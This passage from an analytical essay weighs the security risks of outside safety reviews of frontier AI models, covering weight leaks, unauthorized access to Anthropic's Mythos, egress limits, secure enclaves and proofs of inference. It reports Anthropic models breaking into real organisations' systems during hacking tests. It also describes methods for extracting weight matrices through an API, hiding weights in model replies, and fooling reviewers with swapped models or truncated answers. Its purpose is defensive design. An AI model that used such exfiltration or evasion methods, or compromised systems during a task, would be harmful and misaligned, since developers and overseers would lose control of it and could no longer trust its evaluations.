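Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible result of the other seven risks. Model theft corresponds to the loss of weights, and capability reconstruction corresponds to the loss of trade secrets. Hazardous evaluation details have no category of their own and fall mostly under accidental exposure.

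The categories overlap. The example for access persistence, an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone, looks more like accidental exposure. The example for credential compromise fits reviewers better. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and had used the tokens to copy large amounts of data. A reviewer with a working login to a developer's systems is in much the same position as the chatbot's vendor.

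Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. These are their ratings for six types of access and four of the risks:

| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
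| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

A rating of "high" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps a good deal, and "low" means that it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings measure how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how often attacks happen or how much damage follows. A designer can therefore use them to choose safeguards, but not as a substitute for Δp.

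The ratings also don't account for what people can do without being reviewers. Query access has a "high" rating for jailbreak risk, but every customer of a released model can send queries, so a reviewer of that model adds almost nothing to the risk. The rating matters more before release, or when the reviewer has a helpful-only version that customers will never see.

The row on reading internals rates access to both the weights and the activations as "High". That is fair for the weight file, because anyone who can copy it can steal the model. It is probably too severe for the restricted interface that most of the deeper tests require, which returns only a few activations at a time and doesn't let the user take the model.

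Hurel and colleagues conclude that the power to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access, because an attacker who gets it can alter how the model behaves. They consider queries and evaluation data the least dangerous overall. They say every type carries some risk, and that stolen credentials and forgotten accounts increase it.

#### Where the ratings come from

The ratings are based on expert judgement. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the report draws on 39 experts in all, including people from frontier developers. Participants and other specialists commented on drafts in early 2026. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical, and they want data from real evaluations to replace opinion where possible.

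Google supported the project behind *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Binding review would cover Google, so the company has an interest in how dangerous reviewers look, although the report carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's. The recommendations do not obviously favour developers. On RUSI's summary page, they begin with a call not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

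The report's scope limits its use for binding review more than its funding does. Hurel and colleagues considered evaluation companies and independent researchers but left out government regulators and law enforcement. They propose safeguards on the assumption that a contract or memorandum of understanding sets the terms of access. A regulator acting under a statute may not need the developer's agreement, so the report is least reliable for the reviewers most likely to have binding power.

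### Leaks through outsiders

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers full copies of its language model LLaMA, including the weights. The complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had no technical way to stop recipients from copying the files they held.

Accounts differ on whether the LLaMA leak counts as a leak from a safety review. Hurel and colleagues write that the researchers were to work on safety and security safeguards. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who argue for examining models in secure rooms, describe a slow release to researchers and partners and note that the leak did not come specifically from audit access. If the release was meant for research in general, as their description suggests, the leak is good evidence about the risk of handing out weights but weaker evidence about the honesty of safety reviewers.

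The French developer Mistral lost a 70-billion-parameter model, known online as "miqu", in a similar way in January 2024. Volkov and colleagues report that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. They mention an external evaluation as one possible source of the leak, but explain in a note that the companies were business partners developing applications. Mistral could have kept the weights and let the partners send queries, but it relied on the discretion of the partners' employees instead.

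Neither leak required a sophisticated attack. Once enough people have a file they can copy, it takes only one of them to publish it.

The case closest to outside review involves Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports, based on an unnamed source and documents, that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. A Slashdot post of the same title quotes the report at length. One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The group guessed the new model's web address from the format of earlier ones, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

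The members built simple websites with Mythos and avoided questions about hacking, so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source's screenshots and live demonstration give their account some support (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The source also told Bloomberg that the group could reach other unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

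The group could query the model but did not have the weights, so Anthropic, unlike Meta and Mistral, could in principle end the access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the weakness to restricting the model through vendor environments instead of technical controls. An account approved for some Anthropic models apparently also gave access to another. Requiring a separate permission for each model would have prevented this, even after the address became known.

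#### A regulator that lost companies' files

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, told BioNTech that attackers had accessed documents about the COVID-19 vaccine the company was developing with Pfizer. The companies had submitted the documents in their application for approval, and the agency had stored them on its own server. Nobody had breached the companies' systems, according to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020).

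The European Medicines Agency limited the breach to a single IT application, but some of the documents reached the internet in January (Oakes, 2021, *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack*). Three days later, the agency announced that someone had manipulated the leaked documents before publishing them (Mezher, 2021, *Cyberattack*).

This is the best precedent for what critics of binding review fear. The companies needed the agency's approval, so they had to submit the files. Their own good security did not help them because they had no control over the agency's copy. An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by reading sensitive files on the developer's machines, which would be much less practical for a drug regulator with thousands of applicants. If the AI regulator builds its own archive instead, its situation will closely resemble the drug agency's.

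### How much a clean record proves

No documented case shows a safety reviewer leaking a frontier developer's weights or trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues illustrate their categories with real incidents, but warn that the incidents did not necessarily arise from outside evaluations. Of their examples, only the LLaMA leak began with outsiders whom a developer had approved to study a model.

The Mythos case may be an exception, depending on what counts as a safety reviewer. The contractor's employee evaluated Anthropic's models and so was a reviewer in the broad sense, but it is not clear from the reports whether the work concerned safety. The theft of METR's API key also comes close to being an exception, but METR was the victim and the key did not give access to any secret model.

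Outside evaluation has also caused harm other than leaks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests run with the security company Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). None of Anthropic's secrets leaked, so the incident adds nothing to Δp. A designer who counts only leaks would therefore miss it, though it is one of the other harms of review that reduce the benefit B.

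The lack of known leaks by reviewers is weak evidence that the risk is low, because until recently reviewers had little worth leaking. Even in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of none with white-box access to a closed model, and reviewers who never held a model's weights could not have leaked them.

Some leaks also go unnoticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion. The Mythos group became known because a member talked to a journalist. Victims may not disclose the leaks they do find, and Hurel and colleagues note that no comprehensive system exists for reporting such incidents publicly.

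Even a complete record would be too short. Suppose that reviewers had so far spent 300 person-years with deep access and that nobody had leaked anything. If each reviewer had a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a record that clean would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So 300 person-years without an incident would be reasonable grounds for thinking that the rate is below 1%, but almost no evidence that it is below 0.01%. Showing that would take about 30,000 person-years by the same calculation. Nobody will have that much experience of frontier AI review for a very long time, and until then any figure for a reviewer's reliability is mostly a judgement.

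### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They show which assumptions matter most, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

Suppose that n employees and contractors can reach a secret and that each has an independent chance q of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

p₀ = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 500 insiders and a yearly chance of 0.01% each, p₀ is about 4.9%. Now add k reviewers, each with a yearly chance r of leaking, and a second site that holds a copy of the secret and has a yearly chance s of a breach. The added risk is

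Δp = (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − r)ᵏ(1 − s)].

The factor (1 − p₀) is there because a reviewer makes no difference in a year when the secret would have leaked anyway.

Ten reviewers who are as reliable as the insiders and work at the developer's site, without a second copy of the weights, raise the total risk from 4.88% to 4.97%. A second copy at a site with a 1% chance of breach alone adds about 0.95 percentage points, ten times as much as the reviewers. The table varies one assumption at a time.

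| Assumption | Yearly risk without review | Added by review, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, each as reliable as an insider | 4.9% | 0.10 |
| The same, with access for two months | 4.9% | 0.02 |
| The same, but only 50 insiders can reach the secret | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| The same, with a further 20% risk from outside attackers | 23.9% | 0.08 |
| Ten reviewers, each 10 times as likely to leak as an insider | 4.9% | 0.95 |
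| Ten reviewers, each 100 times as likely to leak | 4.9% | 9.1 |
| A second copy at a site with a 0.1% risk of breach | 4.9% | 0.10 |
| A second copy at a site with a 1% risk of breach | 4.9% | 0.95 |
| A second copy at a site with a 5% risk of breach | 4.9% | 4.8 |

The number of insiders hardly affects how much risk reviewers add in absolute terms, but it greatly affects the relative increase. Ten reviewers raise the risk by about 2% if 500 people already know a secret, and by about 20% if only 50 do. In both cases the risk rises by 0.10 percentage points, which is the figure to compare with the benefit of the review. A developer that has worked hard to keep a secret among a few people will still feel, with some reason, that reviewers undo part of that work.

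The objection succeeds only if H, the harm from losing the secret, is more than 1/Δp times B, the harm that a year of review prevents. That threshold is about 1,050 with ten ordinary reviewers and no second copy, about 105 with the second copy alone at a 1% risk, and 11 with reviewers who are 100 times as likely to leak as insiders. H might be enormous for weights that could help someone build a biological weapon, but B would also be large if review kept such a model from being released without adequate safeguards.

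The formula makes an important error by treating every leak as independent. If all ten reviewers keep their notes on one office network, a single break-in exposes everything they hold, however trustworthy they are. It is better to count that network as a second site, even if it holds no model weights. If everything sensitive stays on Anthropic's equipment, METR's six employees there would add only about 0.06 points to the risk, using the example's figures.

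Security failures at a second site range from carelessness to espionage. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, score scenarios from 1 to 5 on the resources an attack needs and on how far it depends on a motivated attacker. Accidentally posting a key in public scores 1 on both scales, while a state breaking into the evaluator's systems to steal weights scores 5 on both. Targeted phishing of evaluators and a reviewer storing login details in an unsecured folder fall in between. The scenarios are invented, so they give no value for s. But well-intentioned reviewers alone do not make s small, because the scenarios that need the fewest resources involve no malice.

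A site's risk of breach probably also rises with the value of what it holds. A foreign intelligence service may have no interest in a small nonprofit that holds one developer's test results, but it would if the nonprofit had a copy of the weights. An estimate of s based on an organisation's past record will therefore be too low once the organisation receives the weights.

### Reviewers whose decision is worth influencing

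A reviewer who can stop a release attracts attention from the developer, which wants approval, and possibly from a rival that wants a delay or a hostile state that wants the model. In the worked example, if this attention makes each of ten reviewers ten times as likely to leak as an insider, together they add as much risk as a second copy of the weights at a site with a 1% chance of breach. Any estimate of the risk from binding review therefore depends heavily on how much more likely reviewers are to leak than insiders, which nobody has measured.

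The attack on the European Medicines Agency is some evidence that the multiplier is above one. The attackers struck while the agency was considering the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine, and someone altered the documents before releasing them. This makes much more sense for an attacker who wants to damage trust in the vaccine or its approval than for one who only wants to copy it. *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary hosted by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, cites a newspaper report that blamed Russian and Chinese hackers.

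However, the same summary cites a BBC report that Russian spies had targeted vaccine researchers directly, even though researchers had no say over approval. The agency may have attracted attackers because it held valuable files, and might have done so even if its opinions had been purely advisory. One breach is not enough to tell whether the attackers were drawn by the files or by the agency's role in approval.

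Much of the pressure on a binding reviewer would not threaten secrets, because the party with the most to gain from a favourable verdict is usually the developer, which already knows them. If the developer bribes or bullies the reviewer, it corrupts the decision but does not expose the model's weights. A rival or a hostile state is more worrying, since a single break-in could let it both steal files and tamper with the review. Tlaie and Farrell's scenario of state espionage includes both aims.

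Advisory reviewers attract some of this attention too, because a developer can lose customers over a published finding that its model is dangerous, even if it releases the model on time. Only the extra attention that binding reviewers attract counts against binding review. If an advisory reviewer were three times as likely to leak as an insider, and a binding reviewer ten times as likely, ten advisory reviewers would add 0.28 percentage points to the risk and ten binding reviewers would add 0.95. The power to make binding decisions would therefore account for about 0.66 points.

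Binding review may also gather several developers' secrets in one place, since a country is likely to have only one regulator. Suppose that five developers each leave a copy of their weights with a reviewer. The expected number of stolen models is 0.05 a year whether the copies are held at five separate sites, each with a 1% yearly risk of breach, or at one shared site with the same risk. But the shared site is a much more valuable target, so attackers would put more effort into it, and a single breach would expose all five developers' models. On the other hand, one large regulator can afford guards and security engineers that five small evaluators could not. Which effect is larger depends on the budget, so the critics' objection is stronger if a legislature creates the regulator without funding its security.

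The multiplier affects secrecy only when the same person has both a vote and access to secret information. A board member who votes on releases without ever seeing the training methods may be worth bribing, but cannot leak those methods. A designer can therefore give the vote to some people and deep access to others, but the voters then depend on what the others choose to tell them.

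## Letting reviewers test a model without holding its weights

Reviewers can test a model without receiving a copy of its weights, the kind of file that leaked from Meta and Mistral. A developer can let them work through an interface, in a supervised room or inside a secure enclave, or it can give them cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. Each of these options requires reviewers to trust the developer less than the one before. The developer's need to trust reviewers does not fall as steadily, because reviewers in a supervised room usually see more than those using an interface.

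### Structured access through an interface

Under structured access, reviewers run chosen operations on a model through a controlled interface and never receive a copy. The simplest version is the ordinary API that customers use. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would give trusted outsiders more access in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They sorted the access outsiders might want into five groups: sampling answers, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background material such as training data or copies of the model saved during training.

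A review through such an interface could run as follows:

1. The developer puts a fixed version of the model behind the interface and lists the operations that reviewers may run.
2. It gives the reviewer a key that works for that version only.
3. The reviewer sends a request, for example a prompt with an instruction to return the activations of layer 40 at the last word.
4. Software checks the request against the list and the reviewer's quota, and the developer's machines carry it out.
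5. The reviewer receives the listed result and nothing else, and both sides keep a log.

To fine-tune the model, the reviewer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy on its own machines. The reviewer then sends prompts to that copy through a separate address, and the developer deletes the copy after the review.

The weight file never leaves the developer's computers, but some results reveal a little about it. Before a language model picks a word, it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W with one row per entry:

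z = Wh.

A language model scores every entry in its vocabulary by multiplying a vector of d numbers by its final weight matrix, W. The resulting lists of scores therefore all lie in a space of at most d dimensions, and d may be only about 10,000 when the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Someone who collects slightly more than d complete lists can work out d and recover W up to a change of coordinates. Nicholas Carlini and others published an attack of this kind in 2024.

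An attacker cannot run the model with W alone, because W is only the last of many layers. But a developer may treat d, an architectural detail, as a trade secret. The interface can round the scores or return only the highest few, though this makes the reviewer's statistics somewhat less precise. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) think legal agreements could plausibly handle the risk, perhaps with software that detects the systematic queries an extraction needs.

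Reviewers cannot use an interface to run tests that its designers did not foresee. A reviewer who thinks of a new way to measure activations may need to insert code between the model's layers, which Bucknall and Trager list as a separate form of access. The researchers they interviewed agreed that mature methods for explaining a model's internals would be especially valuable in evaluations, but disagreed about whether such methods were attainable. Those methods often require reading and changing the internals. Reviewers also cannot see training records through an interface unless the developer adds them.

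A developer can notice abuse in its logs. Extraction looks like thousands of near-random prompts that each request the full list of scores, and a stolen key may show up as requests from an unfamiliar network. Reviewers would find it harder to notice if the developer connected them to a safer model than the one it will release, because the interface would not reveal the swap. To check, they can hold back some questions, put them to the released model through an ordinary customer account, and compare the answers. A large difference would be a reason to reopen the review, but small ones mean little because models give varying answers anyway.

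Bucknall and Trager also recommended that developers keep old versions of their models available and tell researchers which version they are using. Both measures require few resources, and a binding reviewer needs both because an approval means little if nobody can tell which model it covers.

### The reviewer's own secrets

When a reviewer sends test questions through the developer's interface, the developer can read them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods of outside evaluation neglect this side of the problem, and they call the full problem mutual privacy. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_M the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same two sets for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

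P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

The evaluator needs activations, architectural details and training data. The model's owner doesn't directly need the test questions, but it does need assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and handles sensitive material securely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator at work, but an owner who watches closely enough also sees the questions.

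A developer that knows the scoring method may be able to cheat without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected the official test from the steering wheel position, speed and other conditions, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

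Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", meaning they keep no record of what a customer sends, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt whether an evaluator could verify this. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

There is a reasonable case for letting the developer see the tests. After ARC, METR's predecessor, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote in 2023 that they could have helped ARC find more if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would give evaluators much of the same benefit and leave them more independent. Their reply is stronger for binding review, because the developer has more to gain from knowing the questions. A reviewer can also share its method after the verdict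 while keeping the questions secret.

Today evaluators have little bargaining power, since a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and seriously compromise the security of models. A statute that simply ordered developers to "provide full access" would risk that result. One remedy Bucknall and colleagues suggest is a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' material and passes on only what each side may know. This needs no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and a thief who broke into it would get both sides' material.

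### A supervised room

A supervised room is a guarded workplace, usually at the developer's site, where reviewers use company machines. These machines are connected to the computers that run the model but not to the internet. Reviewers leave phones, laptops and storage devices outside. They send in their programs and test questions beforehand so that staff can scan them for malicious software. Once in the room, reviewers can write and run whatever else they need. Staff check every note and file before it leaves.

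Reviewers on site can do things that no interface offers, such as trying a technique they have just invented, following an odd result into the original logs, or asking an engineer what a file means. The three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion had some of these advantages. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, they worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board that OpenAI's agents had used. That job would have been hard to specify in advance as a list of permitted operations.

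Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine models during training as well, which would require access to raw chains of thought in bulk. According to the same digest, Apollo would limit the risk to trade secrets by keeping the work on machines the developer controls and restricting how fast data can leave them.

The room protects the weights well if the guards do their job. It does little to protect trade secrets, because reviewers remember what they read. It may also make the reviewer's privacy worse, since the questions are now on the developer's machines and an observer may be watching. The developer could agree to monitor only what leaves the machines, but then it would not know whether reviewers were keeping to the agreed tests.

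Some tests are also impractical in the room. Reviewers cannot use their own computing clusters or easily consult a specialist in another city. A government body may refuse to put classified questions on a company's machine. Reviewers also cannot run tests that need a live internet connection or experiments that take longer than the visit. A regulator could allow longer experiments by keeping a permanent team on site, but then more people would know more secrets.

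Attempts to copy the weights leave traces, such as a blocked transfer, a storage device found at the door or an unexplained rise in outgoing data. Stealing an idea leaves no such evidence, so the theft may go unnoticed until a competitor starts using the idea, and by then the competitor can plausibly say that its own staff thought of it.

#### What a limit on outgoing data can stop

Restricting how much data may leave a building is one of the simplest protections for weights. If a file has size S and the limit is L per day, copying it out takes at least

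T = S / L.

Suppose that the weights take up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and that the limit on outgoing data is 100 megabytes, or 10⁸ bytes, a day. Copying out the weights would then take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and by then the model would be worthless. A written training method of a few kilobytes would use a tiny part of one day's allowance.

| What a thief wants | Size | Shortest time at 100 MB a day |
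|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 TB | 27 years |
| The weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 GB | 7 years |
| A million chains of thought of 20 KB each | 20 GB | 200 days |
| A training method on two pages | 5 KB | 4 seconds |

The limit therefore protects weights and large collections of data, but not trade secrets that someone can write down briefly.

The limit has to cover the whole site, because ten reviewers with 100 megabytes each can work together to remove the full weights in under three years. A network limit also doesn't prevent physical theft. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the room also needs searches and sealed ports.

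The export limit somewhat hinders legitimate work. If each layer of a model outputs 16,384 two-byte numbers per word, the activations for one word at one layer take up 33 kilobytes. A reviewer could export about 3,000 of these a day, enough for one word from each of 3,000 transcripts. If each transcript had 1,000 words, exporting the activations for every word would take more than two and a half years. Reviewers would therefore have to run their analysis inside the room and take out only the scores.

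Rinberg reports on LessWrong that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to prevent theft of its weights, an idea Ryan Greenblatt had earlier proposed on the same site. A limit is easier to set for a review room than for the computers that serve the public, because a model that writes a billion words a day sends out several gigabytes. An intruder could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary replies. One check is to rerun the model and compare the outputs. *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, also on LessWrong, explains that the hardware and the way a server groups requests cause small variations, but that rerunning a model with the same random seed still reproduces over 98% of its output. An intruder can therefore hide much less in the replies.

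### A secure enclave

In an ordinary computer, whoever operates the machine can read its memory. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the operator should be unable to read, because the processor encrypts them with a key that stays inside the chip. A developer and a reviewer can use one to combine the weights with the test questions while neither sees the other's material:

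1. The two sides agree on a program and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip then signs a statement that contains the program's hash and a new encryption key belonging to this enclave. This signed statement is the remote attestation.
3. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with the one they agreed on.
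4. The developer encrypts the weights and the reviewer encrypts the tests, in such a way that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program decrypts both inside the enclave and runs the tests.
6. The enclave sends the agreed outputs to the agreed recipients and then shuts down.

The security of the test depends on the program that runs it. If either side could run arbitrary code, the reviewer could send out the weights disguised as test results, and the developer could save the reviewer's questions. Each side therefore has to approve the other's code. This creates a new secrecy problem, because the developer's code for running the model and the reviewer's code for grading answers may both contain trade secrets.

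The technical report by Andrew Trask and colleagues, summarised in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, offers a partial solution. Each side breaks its code into pieces so simple that most reveal nothing valuable. It may black out the rest, but the hidden parts can use only operations on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The other side can then approve the code without reading all of it, because the hidden parts cannot send data out. When someone submits code, a program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations.

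Enclaves suit fixed sets of questions. A designer could also let reviewers type new questions over an encrypted connection without changing the approved program. But a new kind of operation, such as altering a different set of activations, needs a new round of approval, which may delay a reviewer who is following a hunch by days each time.

#### The pilots

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an enclave evaluation with PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets organisations compute on data they do not share. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. Moving the material into the enclave and running the test took just over a minute. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights. OpenMined's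 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

Google DeepMind and Brundage's institute AVERI got closer in the summer of 2026, when they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from the previous year, on questions about harmful content. The questions came from an unused reserve that MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, keeps for its AILuminate safety test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then separately evaluated the same model with private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context.

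Both evaluations ran on a machine in Google's cloud with a single Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run, and it gave Google a confidential report. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, written for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. They consider this two-way secrecy most important for tests of hacking ability and for tests by government bodies.

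The pilot shows that a developer and an outside evaluator can run a real commercial model on real private questions in this way. The technical report is frank about what it did not establish:

- **The code.** Rebuilding the model entirely from open-source parts was too much work, so some of Google's own code stayed in the program. The evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
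- **The attestation.** Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators relied partly on Google to confirm that Google could not see their questions.
- **The operating system.** Outsiders had checked how Google builds the enclave's operating system, but nobody outside could rebuild it and confirm that they got the same result, because the process uses private signing keys.

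The partners published no safety score, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the evaluation itself. Both teams worked with sets of prompts, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they fine-tuned the model or examined its activations. The pilot is therefore good evidence for using enclaves in black-box tests, but it provides little evidence about the deeper tests that some claims require.

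Model size is another obstacle. The GPU in the pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13. The technical report lists encrypted clusters of several machines as the next milestone. Encryption slows computation by under 5%, according to Nvidia measurements cited in the report. Most of the pilot's cost came from legal agreements and manual code review. A regulator could reduce those costs by writing one standard contract and approving one standard program for all developers.

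#### Weaknesses in the hardware

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip's manufacturer. Users have to rely on the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware (the low-level software built into the chip) and the chip's resistance to side channels. A side channel is anything that lets an observer infer a secret indirectly, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses.

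Security researchers have broken enclaves from several manufacturers by exploiting firmware errors and by physically tampering with the machine. Manufacturers fix many of the firmware errors, but a fix cannot protect a secret that has already leaked. Some attacks extract the key that signs attestations, which would let an attacker falsely attest that an enclave is running the approved program.

Physical attacks matter most when the machine's owner has a reason to carry one out. Nvidia's threat model for the H100 leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, ran the data centre and took part in the attestation. It already controlled the weights, so the enclave was mainly needed to hide the evaluator's questions from Google. An evaluator with ordinary safety questions can accept this arrangement,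 but an intelligence agency with classified ones may not.

Moving the enclave to the reviewer's site would protect the questions better, but it would put an encrypted copy of the weights at a second site, where an attacker with time and physical access might extract them. A neutral data centre gives neither side physical control, though it still creates a second copy. For most reviews, the developer's site seems the best choice, because a leak of the questions is easier to repair than a leak of the weights.

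A compromised enclave may behave exactly like a sound one. To detect a leak, the reviewer can put a few made-up facts into the questions and later check whether the developer's newer models know them. If the models do, the questions have leaked, but if they don't, the developer may still have read the questions and kept them out of its training data. Developers have no comparable test for the weights other than finding a stolen copy.

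Even a perfect enclave does not show that customers get the model the reviewer tested. Attestation identifies the program running in the enclave, but a developer could load safer weights into that program than the ones it deploys. The program can partly address this by including a hash of the weights in its result, but someone must then check that the machines serving customers have loaded weights with the same hash. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes using enclaves for this check too, so that users can verify that they are talking to a model that passed its audit. Song points out that this kind of attestation is tied to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that uses those chips could offer the assurance for only part of its service.

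### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer, without relying on a chip manufacturer or revealing the weights. It seems odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it. A small example shows how. Suppose that a server claims that C = AB, where A and B are matrices with n rows and n columns. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. The checker can instead choose a list of n random numbers, r, and test whether

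A(Br) = Cr,

which takes only about 3n². If C is wrong anywhere and both sides calculate modulo a prime number p, the test misses the error with a probability of at most 1/p. With p close to 2⁶⁴, that is less than one in ten billion billion.

The checker in this example has to see A and B, but newer methods remove that requirement. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties the developer to one set of weights W without disclosing them. For each prompt x and answer y, the developer then produces a proof that y = F(W, x), where F is the calculation the model performs. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can run a program that accepts or rejects the proof.

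The difficulty has been the amount of computation required. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an earlier system that could handle models of up to 13 billion parameters and took up to fifteen minutes to prove one answer. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

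The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters and public weights, which uses about 17 billion parameters for each word. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, which then covers about 16 million requests |
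| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one H100 |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead per GPU, compared with just running the model | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

A developer could not afford to generate a proof for every answer it gives customers at 72 times the normal cost, but a review needs far fewer proofs. For 10,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 26 hours. The proofs would take up 188 gigabytes, and a single server could check them within a couple of days.

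#### What FlashProve proves

Those 26 hours cover only one token per answer by default, according to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve. Each proof checks the token that the model rates most likely to follow the preceding text. That is enough for a multiple-choice test in which the answer is one letter, but proving 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take 3 million proofs, or about 320 days on one H100. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard.

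FlashProve does not check sampling, the random process chatbots usually use to pick each word. It also does not detect when an answer has been cut short, so in a safety test a developer could remove the dangerous second half of a reply and still supply a valid proof for the rest. Its 1,024-token limit excludes the long tasks reviewers use to test agents.

FlashProve also proves the answers of a whole-number substitute for the model. Exact proofs need whole-number arithmetic, but developers run their models with rounded decimals, and the results can differ slightly between machines. The most likely token in FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Song concludes that an honest company that runs the ordinary model will sometimes be unable to prove its own answers. A reviewer would have to test the substitute and assume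 that the version customers use behaves the same way, which is probably true of general ability but less certain for behaviour that depends on a close choice between two words.

Two systems that appeared within weeks of FlashProve avoid some of these limits but have others. Solberg's Sable proves entire replies, including the random choice of words, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

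FlashProve-Next, Song's design, leaves the ordinary model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculations, within a tolerance for rounding. With its default settings, a company could replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that has secretly switched to a cheaper model, but it is far too lax for a safety decision. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's full proof of a response used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

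#### Errors, and the reviewer's questions

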